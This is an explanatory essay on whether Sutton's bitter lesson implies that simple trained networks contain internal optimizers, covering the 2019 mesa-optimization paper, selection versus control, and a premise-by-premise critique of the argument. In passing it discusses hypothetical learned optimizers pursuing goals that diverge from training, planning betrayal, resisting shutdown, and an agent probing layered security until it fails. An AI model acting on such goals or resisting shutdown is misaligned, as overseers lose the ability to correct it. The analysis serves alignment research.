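# The bitter lesson and the case for expecting internal optimizers in simple architectures

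## What the bitter lesson says

The bitter lesson is Rich Sutton's thesis that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that use growing amounts of computation end up beating methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards), set it out in a short essay in March 2019.

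Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, draw an inference that is not in Sutton's essay. They argue that if a plain network with little built-in knowledge masters a complicated task, training has probably produced a search or learning process inside it. Such a network would be an internal optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself searches for outputs that score well on some criterion. To see how much this inference adds to the essay, we need a few terms from machine learning and, above all, we need to distinguish what designers write from what training finds.

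### Architecture, weights and training

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function (a common one turns negative results into zero), and passes the results to the next layer. The architecture is the network's fixed design, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output.

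DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, makes a good example because its parts are easy to tell apart. Its network, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move, together with a forecast v of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. At the start the weights are random, and so is the play. The program then plays against itself, choosing moves with a tree search that runs through possible continuations. Each game yields something to compare the network's outputs with: the actual result z, and the move probabilities π at which the search arrived. A loss function turns the discrepancy into one number:

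l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights. If the network forecast 0.2 and the game ended in a win, the first term is 0.64; a forecast of 0.3 would make it 0.49. The second term shrinks as p gets closer to π, and the third, scaled by the constant c, penalizes large weights. Gradient descent lowers the loss. It computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. AlphaZero's training took 700,000 such steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions.

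The designers wrote the architecture, the loss, the rules of each game and the tree search, but training produced the weights, which hold what the network learned about chess. The team used the same architecture for all three games and trained a separate copy for each. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a copy trained on chess cannot play Go well. An architecture limits what a network could compute, but what it does compute depends on training, so nobody can work that out from the design alone.

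### The claim and the reason for it

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the biggest lesson of seventy years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the ...". His reason is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, a generalisation of Moore's law. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, say that the amount of computation a fixed budget buys doubles every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, the same money buys four to eight times as much computation after three years, and roughly a hundred to a thousand times as much after ten.

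Yet Sutton complains that most researchers have worked as if the available computation were constant. If it were, building in what they know about chess or phonetics would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But as computation grows, that knowledge becomes less valuable and methods that rely on more computation become practical. Sutton concedes that the two approaches need not conflict, but thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other and people grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Hand-written knowledge also complicates a program, which makes it harder to scale up.

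In the historical pattern Sutton describes, built-in knowledge helps at once and pleases the researcher who supplied it. Later it plateaus and even gets in the way, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning. Search roughly means generating candidate solutions and choosing among them by some criterion. Learning means adjusting a program's numbers to fit data or experience.

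### Four cases

Most computer chess researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game's special structure, but IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through what Sutton calls "massive, deep search", with learning playing little part. Sutton's account is simplified, because Deep Blue also used plenty of human knowledge. Its designers told the engineering conference Hot Chips that they aimed to put every evaluation term from the chess books on their chip. The machine had 480 chess chips, which together examined 200 million positions a second.

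A cleaner example came twenty years later with AlphaZero, which started from only the rules of chess. Its opponent Stockfish, a champion program of 2016, still scored positions by features that people had chosen, such as pawn structure and king safety, and used many chess-specific shortcuts in its search. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and that the fully trained version lost none of a hundred games against it. AlphaZero examined only 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but a great deal of its computation had gone into learning beforehand, with 5,000 specialised processors generating practice games. "More search wins" is therefore a poor summary of the lesson.

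Computers took longer to play Go well. In *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012) count about 200 possible moves a turn, compared with 37 in chess. They report that the best formulas for judging a position stayed at beginner level, partly because a stone can decide the game hundreds of moves after a player places it. From 2006, programmers got around this difficulty with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games and averaging the results of those that began with that move. It then concentrates further simulations on the moves that have done well. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level on the full board with minimal knowledge of Go.

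The rest of the progress came from learning. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues trained one network on 30 million positions from human games to predict the expert's move, and another to predict the winner. Their program, AlphaGo, used both networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, and it beat the European champion 5–0. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play. It won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

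The AlphaGo Zero team also ran something close to a controlled test of Sutton's claim. They trained a second network with the same architecture on expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Imitating people had helped early and then held the program back, which fits the pattern Sutton describes.

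Sutton's summary of speech recognition leaves out some useful detail. In 1971 a study group under the AI pioneer Allen Newell advised using many more sources of knowledge, on six levels from acoustics to meaning, and DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded several groups to try this. The Hearsay system had separate modules, each with its own area of expertise. Dragon, which James and Janet Baker developed in 1974, instead used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as the audible output of a sequence of hidden states. An algorithm estimates the model's probabilities from recordings.

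Sutton writes that the statistical methods won. According to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, the winner of the 1976 challenge was Harpy, whose novelty was beam search, a way of following only the most promising candidates at each step. Huang, Baker and Reddy group Harpy with Dragon as systems resting on a single, fairly simple statistical principle, so Sutton's example stands, and it involves search as well as learning. Their history complicates the moral a little. The statistical approach kept Newell's levels as nested hidden Markov processes. Huang, Baker and Reddy also credit massive training data alongside cheap computation, while Sutton mentions the data only in passing. Deep networks later replaced more hand-made parts, including some of the signal processing that engineers had refined over thirty years.

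Early computer vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, for "generalized cylinders" (solid shapes standing in for the parts of an object) or for SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of distinctive patches in an image. Deep networks replaced all of these through learning alone, with no search when the network processes an image. Sutton argues that the designers of these networks keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution means applying the same small set of weights at every place in the image, so that training doesn't have to discover the same edge detector separately for each location. Convolution therefore still builds in a little human knowledge about images.

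### Two conclusions

Sutton draws two conclusions from these cases, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first is that researchers should prefer search and learning, because these are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they are given.

The second conclusion is that the contents of minds are, in Sutton's words, "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetry. He argues that they should build in only "meta-methods", procedures that can find and capture this complexity themselves. The historical record supports this conclusion less directly than the first. Decades of failed hand-coding show that researchers did not find a compact description of what a mind contains, but not that no such description exists or that a training process would never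 find one.

Both conclusions concern the choice that researchers face, not the algorithm that a trained network runs. Sutton writes that good approximations to the world's complexity are needed, but that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". "Our methods" are the procedures that people write and then run at scale. The four cases fit that reading. Deep Blue's engineers wrote its look-ahead, DeepMind's researchers wrote the tree search in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and the speech researchers wrote both the beam search and the rule for estimating probabilities. Sutton doesn't describe any of these cases as a search that training produced by itself.

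Comparing AlphaGo Zero with and without its hand-written search gives an idea of how much the search contributed. Silver and colleagues rated the program on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. With its tree search, it reached 5,185. The raw network, playing whichever move a single forward pass rated most probable, reached 3,055. This was a very large drop, but still close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion. The network had learned a good deal about Go in training, but its rating doesn't show whether it had learned a stock of responses or some form of internal look-ahead.

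One sentence in the essay, "We want AI agents that can discover like we can", comes closer to the alignment writers' inference. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (Hu, 2026) reports that Sutton restated the lesson at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 and argued that an agent should make its discoveries while it runs, from its own actions, observations and rewards. He often criticizes large language models, and that summer he left John Carmack's company Keen to found his own AI lab, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). But such an agent discovers things because its designers gave it a procedure for discovering. Sutton is recommending that people build such a procedure, not predicting that gradient descent will produce one on its own.

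### The scaling hypothesis

A closer precursor to that prediction is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, prompted by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text on the internet. It used a two-year-old architecture and had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Branwen was struck by an ability that OpenAI had not set as a training goal and that no part of the architecture was designed to provide. Given a few examples of a task in its input, such as unscrambling anagrams or translating, GPT-3 could carry on with new ones. Branwen called this meta-learning. It is now usually called in-context learning, which means improving at a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights.

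Branwen took GPT-3 as evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis. On this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly, they need only train larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then "emerge naturally", because it is the easiest way to do well across such a wide range of tasks and data. He contrasted this with a weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, on which researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, although each piece will then scale. Branwen mentions the bitter lesson alongside the scaling hypothesis, but the hypothesis goes further because it makes a claim about what develops inside a single simple network as it grows, whereas Sutton compared methods by their results.

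Branwen also suggested a mechanism. Networks are "lazy" in that, early in training, they learn whatever is quickest to learn, usually surface patterns and memorised fragments. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take, but not every sum in an internet's worth of text. With enough data, the simplest way to predict well is therefore to learn addition itself. He extended the argument to learning. If the text contains enough slightly different tasks, a general procedure for learning tasks will predict better than a separate routine for each.

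Guessing at random gives an error of 8 bits per character of English text, and knowing how often each letter and space occurs lowers that to about 5. People reach roughly 0.7. Once the error is low, the remaining mistakes barely affect it (guessing between "he" and "she" at random adds less than 0.02 bits per character), but removing them requires some understanding of who is who in a story, or of what a freezer does to ice cream. Continuing to optimize a very simple objective could therefore require abilities that nobody specified.

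Branwen had doubted all this for years. The argument had seemed to him like a magic trick, because a low enough loss might well require intelligence, but no real training run ever came near it. GPT-3 changed his mind about whether scaling works, but he still couldn't tell what scaling would bring next. The loss had fallen from about 3.3 to 1.73, in line with earlier trends. He answered "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, that the new abilities would appear at that point.

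## What counts as an internal optimizer

Whether in-context learning makes GPT-3 an internal optimizer depends on the definition. Alignment researchers disagree about what a system must contain to count as an internal optimizer, and even about whether the definition should depend on its contents.

### A definition by internal structure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the definition that most later discussion starts from. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". An objective function is a rule that scores each possibility. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights and uses the loss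 to judge them. If it produces a network that runs its own search, the paper calls gradient descent the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, which is its term for an internal optimizer. The term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent that has formed inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't compare options. They think most image classifiers are like the cap. Gradient descent optimized them for low error, but they don't search for anything themselves.

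The paper also distinguishes two kinds of objective. The internal objective is the criterion an internal optimizer uses in its search. The behavioural objective is the one an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Every object has a behavioural objective, even if it is as trivial as "do exactly what this brick does" for a brick.

Hubinger explained the preference for structure over behaviour in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Suppose we train a network on small mazes that have a green arrow at the exit, and later put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A network that heads for exits and one that heads for green arrows behave identically in training. A network with no objective might also behave the same way, using only a set of heuristics (learned rules that map features of a situation to a response without comparing alternatives). We can't tell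 from behaviour in training which of these networks we have. Which one we get depends only on the inductive bias of the training method, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. To say which solution that bias favours, we need to describe the internals of each.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that nobody can say much about how networks work inside. Hubinger agreed. His definition suits theoretical arguments about what training will produce, but it is hard to apply to any particular network. The 2019 paper acknowledges this difficulty and adds that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

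### Selection and control

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, wrote *Selection vs Control* in reply to the paper. A selection process can try out different options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice matters, while a control process gets one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it can't fly the route again to see whether another turn would have been better. Whether a system performs selection depends on what happens inside it, whereas we judge control from outside, by how effectively the system steers.

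We can measure a selector by comparing its output with a random pick from the same options. But a missile's alternatives are flights that never happened, so an observer has to decide which of them to count.

Demski points out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. It leaves out plants, which achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings without storing a goal in any one place. It also leaves out a missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world and computes its course from a formula. Demski doesn't call this a mistake, but he thinks things start to look like agents at some point short of searching.

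Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well and can't take a move back. It also contains a selection process, because it chooses each move by examining many continuations. Demski considers putting search inside a controller the best way we know to build a powerful one. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, John Wentworth draws a similar distinction between searching the world itself and searching a model of it. Google Maps looks for a route in a model of the roads, whereas a thermostat, or water flowing downhill, works directly on the world.

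Demski later applied his distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher compares options internally, while a mesa-controller steers by learned rules, much as a thermostat does. He thought, with little confidence, that a network without internal search could still do serious harm by steering towards the wrong thing, but would not explicitly plan a betrayal.

### Goals as inputs, and learning without new weights

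Wentworth argues that people rarely plan by producing complete candidates and throwing out the bad ones, which is how many people picture search. Someone who needs groceries finds a gap in the calendar, picks the shop nearest to where they will be then, and leaves the exact route for later. Each constraint rules out a huge number of plans without anyone having to formulate them.

Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes in a goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that scores well on that goal. This makes it retargetable, meaning that the same machinery produces a different plan when given a different goal. The definition doesn't require the search to list candidates, but it does imply that the goal and the machinery must be at least partly separate, since one can vary while the other stays the same.

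A network might also contain a learning algorithm. Demski calls such a network a mesa-learner and uses weather forecasting to show how hard it is to say when one has appeared. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a network will learn that rule in training. If one rainy day only makes another more likely, the network's forecasts will improve once it has seen some rain. This looks like learning from a single example, but the network is only applying a fixed rule about probabilities. If the pattern itself changes over time, for example from alternating rain and sun to a cycle of two wet days and one dry, the network must work out the current pattern from recent days to forecast well. Its fixed rule then starts to resemble a general method of learning.

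Demski wanted to reserve "mesa-learner" for general adaptation of this sort, and was unsure whether GPT-3 qualified. It might learn arithmetic from examples of sums in its input, but he thought it more likely that the examples just indicate which of the many tasks it learned in training is relevant.

### Six hard cases

The definitions classify some ordinary examples differently. Hubinger and colleagues classify the bottle cap themselves, and Demski classifies the thermostat. The other classifications below come from applying the definitions, sometimes to cases the original sources don't discuss.

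| Case | Search with an explicit objective | Control | General-purpose search | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lookup table of perfect chess moves | No | Yes, during a game | No | No |
| A* path-finding | Yes | Only if something follows the route | Yes, for routes | No |
| Network that fits a regression line to its input | Yes, on a loose reading | No | No | Yes |
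| Person acting on habit | No | Yes | Not while the habit runs | No |

A thermostat stores a target temperature, which the dial sets, so it has an explicit objective of a sort. But it doesn't search or plan, because it simply switches the heating on when the room is too cold.

Chess has far too many positions for anyone to build a lookup table that stores a move for each. Such a table's moves could still be exactly those of a program that searched perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns the right output separately for every input is never an internal optimizer. Whoever computed the table did the searching beforehand. This history is irrelevant to Demski's notion of control, because the table steers the game towards a win however it produces its moves.

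A* is a standard algorithm for finding a short route. It repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest total of distance covered so far plus estimated distance remaining, which is often the straight-line distance. It never lists and compares every complete route. A definition of search that required doing so would exclude A*, one of the most familiar search algorithms, which is a good reason to accept Wentworth's wider notion. An ordinary A* program is not an *internal* optimizer, because a person wrote it, but the same algorithm would count as one if training produced it in a network's weights.

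The regression case comes from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. Transformers are the architecture behind GPT-3 and most other language models. Von Oswald and colleagues studied small ones that had to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest version of the task, each number s is roughly the one before it multiplied by an unknown Φ, which the network has to estimate from the sequence so far. The error to minimize is

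L(Φ) = ½ Σ (sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ)²

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, let Φ be the number that multiplies each term to predict the next, and let the error be half the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the actual terms. If Φ starts at 0, the error is 10. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 moves Φ to 1 and reduces the error to 2.5, and a second step moves Φ to 1.5 and reduces the error to 0.625. Further steps approach Φ = 2, which gives 8 as the next number. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, can carry out exactly one such step in a forward pass. The network's weights stay fixed during the pass, and Φ exists only in its temporary activity.

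This fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition if we count values of Φ as the possibilities and L as the objective. But the network needs only the direction in which L falls, so it never has to calculate L or compare two values of Φ. We can also find the same optimum with a single division, which few people would call a search. We add up the products of neighbouring numbers (2 + 8 = 10) and divide by the sum of the squares of all but the last number (1 + 4 = 5).

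Habitual behavior is a problem for the definition because people are supposed to be the prime example of internal optimizers, with evolution as the base optimizer. Matthew Barnett argues in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that people don't meet the definition. Walking around, talking and looking for food involve little explicit search, and he suspects that even in a deliberate decision the brain weighs at most three or four options, after heuristics have eliminated most of the others.

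One reply to Barnett compares three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol would walk out through an open door but never plans to. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape. Bob's psychology is closer to Carol's, but the prison's architect should treat him like Alice. Five layers of security, each 90% reliable, will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty because she would get out only if all five happened to fail at once. Bob will look for a way to make them all fail together. The reply seems right, and it fits the 2019 paper's description of people as running on heuristics as well as optimization. A person who has habits, which are not searches, can still be an internal optimizer if search produces a significant part of what they do.

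### From fitting to planning to having a goal

Much of the confusion comes from using "mesa-optimizer" for three different things. Von Oswald and colleagues use it for a process that fits parameters within a forward pass, and they say they chose the word to stress that training produced the process. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses it for a model that searches for a good answer, for example by planning, instead of memorizing one for each situation. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes mesa-optimization as learned models pursuing objectives that diverge from the training goals, which suggests an agent with a lasting goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not require the two objectives to differ. They treat making the internal objective match the training objective as a separate problem, which they call inner alignment.

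If researchers proved that a language model fits regression lines to numbers in its input, they would have shown that it reduces an error, but not that it plans. The mechanism has no actions to compare, and the fitted line only affects a prediction.

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2019 paper, makes this point more generally in *Two senses of “optimizer”*. A system can be an optimizer because it runs an optimization algorithm, or because it pushes its environment in some direction. A program that solves linear programs (problems of finding the best quantities under fixed constraints) is an optimizer only in the first sense, while a simple reinforcement learner that looks up its actions in a table is one only in the second. Skalse compares a computer that solves large linear programs very fast with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from switching it off. The first may well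 be the better solver, so getting better at solving linear programs does not bring a system closer to resisting shutdown.

Someone replied to Skalse that training can make the change from outside, by producing a mere solver early on and an agent later. That is possible, but showing it requires evidence about what training does, and finding a solver doesn't provide that evidence.

A system can also plan without having a lasting goal. A satellite navigation system compares routes to whatever destination the driver enters. Likewise, a language model might search for a winning move when its input is a grandmaster's game, and for a plausible blunder when its input is a beginner's. If the search is general-purpose, a lasting goal is even harder to identify, because the goal is one of the search's inputs. Someone who finds the search machinery still doesn't know what goals the rest of the network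 will give it, or whether those goals will stay the same when the network's input changes.

To find a lasting goal, researchers would have to vary the situation and see what stays constant, as when they move the green arrow away from the exit. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that even this would be enough. They discuss a measure on which a mouse in a maze has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that this hypothesis predicts its movements. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering fits the hypothesis as well as anything else. If there is cheese, an observer must still decide whether the goal is this piece, any cheese or an end to hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the system leaves the same choice open, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This seems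 too strong for the maze with the arrow, where the larger mazes would provide strong evidence against one of two definite hypotheses. But such a test can only distinguish between goals that the tester has thought of.

Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their real worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search provides enough structure to expect a coherent objective. They consider this assumption reasonable, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such an objective.

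The language model that plans for both grandmasters and beginners shows how search might not be enough to make a system an internal optimizer. Barnett's example of a network in a maze game bears on whether search is necessary. The network is rewarded for opening chests, which require keys. It may learn to follow the wall until a key comes into view and then move towards the key. It doesn't compare plans, but an observer would say that it is seeking keys, and it might go on collecting them where they are useless. *asot consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* uses a thermostat to make the same point, that a system can push the world towards certain states without explicit search.

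Richard Ngo goes further in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), suggesting that a goal may be a model of how the world should be that an agent steers towards without using a scoring function. A rocket fixed on a target doesn't calculate how bad it would be to miss in each direction. An architect may have a clear idea of a cathedral without being able to score all the other cathedrals one could build. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, but if it is right, a researcher who looks for an explicit objective function could miss a real goal.

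In the discussion under Barnett's essay, a coauthor of the 2019 paper was happy to drop the claim that agents are optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that an agent's own goals will generally differ from the criterion by which training selected it. The second claim could be true of a network that never searches. The argument from simple architectures, however, is mainly an argument for expecting search. It supports conclusions about what a network will pursue only with a further inference from search to goals, which is uncertain.

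### Looking for search in a language model

Even someone who cares only about search would have trouble recognizing it in a transformer. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, tries to describe what it would look like. The essay starts from the idea that search narrows a large space of candidates to one solution. Picking one of 2ᴺ candidates takes N bits of optimization, so picking one of 1,024 takes ten. But an image classifier also narrows an enormous range of possible images, layer by layer, to a single label, and that doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization that worries people. So narrowing is too loose a criterion, while requiring a system to list complete candidates is too strict because it would exclude A*.

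A learned search might also work on things that don't look like solutions. Good chess players remember positions from real games as familiar groups of pieces, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network could use a similar shorthand for its candidate solutions, and the more it compresses them, the harder they are to tell from noise. Or it could search through constraints, such as threats that any successful plan must deal with, so it might not represent any candidate moves at that stage.

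The target is just as hard to find. In a hand-written program, we know where it is. A* stores the coordinates of the destination, and a chess program has a function that evaluates positions. Nobody knows what form the target would take in a search learned by gradient descent, or when the calculation would use it.

Researchers often look for such things with probes, small models trained to read some property off a network's internal activity. One team trained probes that could predict "king safety" from the intermediate layers of AlphaZero. The essay warns that the probes may instead have picked up something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board. Even if the information is there, the network may not use it. Researchers can test this by altering the activity and watching what changes, but it is hard to see how they could make a network treat the king as safe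 without disturbing much else that it represents. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the network may just store its candidates in a format that the probe can't read.

Transformers often seem to reach a provisional answer in early layers and refine it in later ones, so a search inside them might alternate between possible solutions and the constraints those solutions violate. The essay allows that transformers may instead rely on a "giant bag of heuristics". It recommends training them on mazes and chess games, where good predictions plausibly require considering future paths and researchers have a better idea of what to look for.

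## The argument from simple architectures to internal optimizers, premise by premise

The closest published statement of the argument is a remark on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. In the summer of 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, someone asked what could go wrong if "GPT-N", an imagined successor that writes as well as a team of experts, wrote research posts about alignment. One respondent thought the most obvious risk was that GPT-N would contain a very capable internal optimizer that understood its own situation. When asked what such an optimizer might be aiming at, the respondent had no particular goal in mind and didn't think it mattered much. The respondent reasoned that mastering language is so hard without something like planning or search that if GPT-N manages it, we should assume there is planning or search inside.

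The respondent then argued more generally that we should expect internal optimizers to the extent that people use "relatively weak learning algorithms on relatively hard tasks". A weak learning algorithm presumably can't do the hard part of a task itself, so it has to produce something that can. The respondent called the weight of this argument "very unclear". The respondent didn't think the risk was very likely in the next few GPT-N models, or possibly ever, because their training only rewards predicting the next piece of text.

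The respondent also thought that the argument hardly depends on which task or learning algorithm we choose. That seems to be a weakness, because programmers struggled for decades to make computers recognize objects in photographs, yet Hubinger and colleagues think that most image classifiers don't search. Something about the task other than its difficulty must matter. The word "weak" is also a problem, because a weaker learning algorithm would gain more from producing an optimizer but is less likely to find one.

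Jacob Cannell made a more confident remark two years later, in a comment on *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022), which makes a longer case for expecting search in trained networks. Cannell called its conclusion "nearly tautological", arguing that training is itself a search through the space of circuits, meaning all the calculations that a network's weights could make it perform. This space contains everything, including general search algorithms. Because they are often useful, enough training should find one.

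But the space also contains lookup tables, wall-following rules and a vast number of other useful things. A network with only a thousand weights that can each take two values has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, a number with 302 digits. AlphaZero's training tried 700,000 settings of a much larger network. What a training run finds depends on where it starts and which changes lower the loss along the way, so knowing that the space contains search algorithms does little to help us predict whether training will find one. Cannell limits the claim to "sufficiently" trained systems, but this makes it hard to refute, because if a network turns out not to search, we can always say that it needed more training.

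### Four premises

Neither remark mentions architecture, and neither gives the steps in between. A full version of the argument needs at least four premises, and the wording here is a reconstruction:

1. A simple architecture with little built-in knowledge masters a complex task.
2. So the ability lies in what training found, and not in what the designers wrote.
3. For complex and varied tasks, searching at run time works better than storing responses, or takes a shorter program.
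4. The network can express such a search, and training can reach it.

The conclusion is that we should expect the trained network to contain an internal optimizer.

The first two premises draw mainly on Sutton's history and Branwen's essay on GPT-3. One objection to them is that the architecture, or more often the training data, already supplies much of the knowledge. For example, AlphaGo's designers wrote hardly any Go strategy into its first network but trained it on human games.

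Premise 3 makes two claims, either of which is enough for the argument. The first is that search gets better results. The second is that search gets the same results with a shorter description, because instructions for finding good moves can be shorter than a list of the moves. Hubinger and colleagues rely mainly on the second claim, along with the idea that training favours simple algorithms. Ivan Vendrov, another commenter on Wentworth's essay, objects that training favours networks with small weights, which need not be short programs.

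Premise 4 also makes two claims, but here the argument needs both. The first is that a network can express an internal optimizer, and the second is that ordinary training would produce one. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, which supports the first claim but doesn't show that ordinary training would arrive at those weights. Even the first claim is in doubt for long searches, since a network with a fixed number of layers can take only a limited number of sequential steps.

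Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because training could still settle on good-enough heuristics when search is better and within reach. The argument also has to assume that training tends to find the better or shorter of the solutions it can reach. How plausible this is depends on how much better search does *in training*. Suppose a large set of heuristics already gets 99% of the score that a searching network would get. Then only the missing 1% pushes gradient descent to replace them, however badly they would do in situations that training never includes.

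### Possible, more probable, or the default

People who accept the argument don't all draw the same conclusion from it. The weakest is that a simple network *might* contain an internal optimizer, which follows from premise 4 alone. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' 2019 work on when internal optimizers arise, discusses why they "may or may not occur" and deliberately keeps to theoretical considerations. It names two factors that could make a difference. The first is the task, meaning the training data and training objective, and the second is the base optimizer, which includes the architecture. The simplicity of the architecture is therefore only one part of the second factor.

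A stronger conclusion is that success makes an internal optimizer more probable than it was before. Vendrov, who had written an essay against the idea that gradient descent selects for inner search, later moved toward this conclusion without accepting the whole argument. One reason to doubt inner search in general is that efficient search needs shortcuts, and a shortcut that works on one problem is often useless on another. A network would then have to learn new shortcuts for every problem, which would remove much of the advantage of a general method.

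Wentworth answers that there are general ways of producing shortcuts. One is to ignore some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier problem. Ignoring a maze's walls, for example, makes the shortest route to the exit a straight line, and the length of that line helps in choosing which corridor to try first. Shortcuts also tend to depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. A person with very little free time benefits from looking for a gap in the calendar first, whether they are planning a holiday or a visit to the cinema. This reply persuaded Vendrov that trained networks were considerably more likely to contain algorithms like A* than Vendrov had thought, but not to accept the argument from short programs.

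The strongest conclusion is that we should expect an internal optimizer by default, unless we have a particular reason not to. Cannell's remark implies this. Wentworth comes close, speaking of a "relatively high chance" of something like a reusable search module that takes in an explicit objective, provided the architecture is expressive enough and the environment varies enough. *Searching for Search*, by contrast, gives little support for any default, because it says we have very little idea what kinds of algorithm to expect neural networks to learn.

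If the harm from internal optimizers would be great enough, someone deciding whether to develop tests for them needs to know only that they are possible, but forecasting what the next large model will contain requires a stronger conclusion.

### Two things called search

Sutton's history seems to support the argument because search is so prominent in it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum gave an even shorter history of AI, in which very clever people failed to engineer sophisticated systems until they began using "very large-scale search". If AI methods succeed by using search, it may seem natural to expect that any successful system also searches internally.

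The commenter made the remark about something else, in the discussion under Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, which contrasts search with design. In design, engineers work out why an aeroplane or a toothbrush will do its job and then build it. In search, people set up a way of scoring programs and use machine learning to look for one that scores well. Flint points out that this would seem strange elsewhere, such as in a chopstick factory where one department made chopsticks of all shapes and another only scored them.

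"Search" in the commenter's history therefore means training. The history is reasonable on that reading, although Flint replied that there are many exceptions, such as self-driving cars, whose engineers design much of the software and use search only for certain parts. But the history covers only how people find networks, not how the networks then work.

The same discussion shows how easily the two meanings get mixed up. Several participants described AlphaZero as a hybrid of design and search, counting it as partly designed because people had written its tree search. One participant then asked whether AlphaZero would be "only search" without the tree search, and noted that it was odd for removing a search to have this effect. It sounds odd because "search" refers both to the tree search, which is over moves, and to training, which is over settings of the weights. Removing the tree search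 leaves a network that training found, which may or may not itself search over anything.

An argument that moves between these meanings is invalid. The fact that large-scale search produced a successful network doesn't imply that the network itself searches. Wheat doesn't search, even though farmers found high-yielding varieties by trying many plants and keeping the best.

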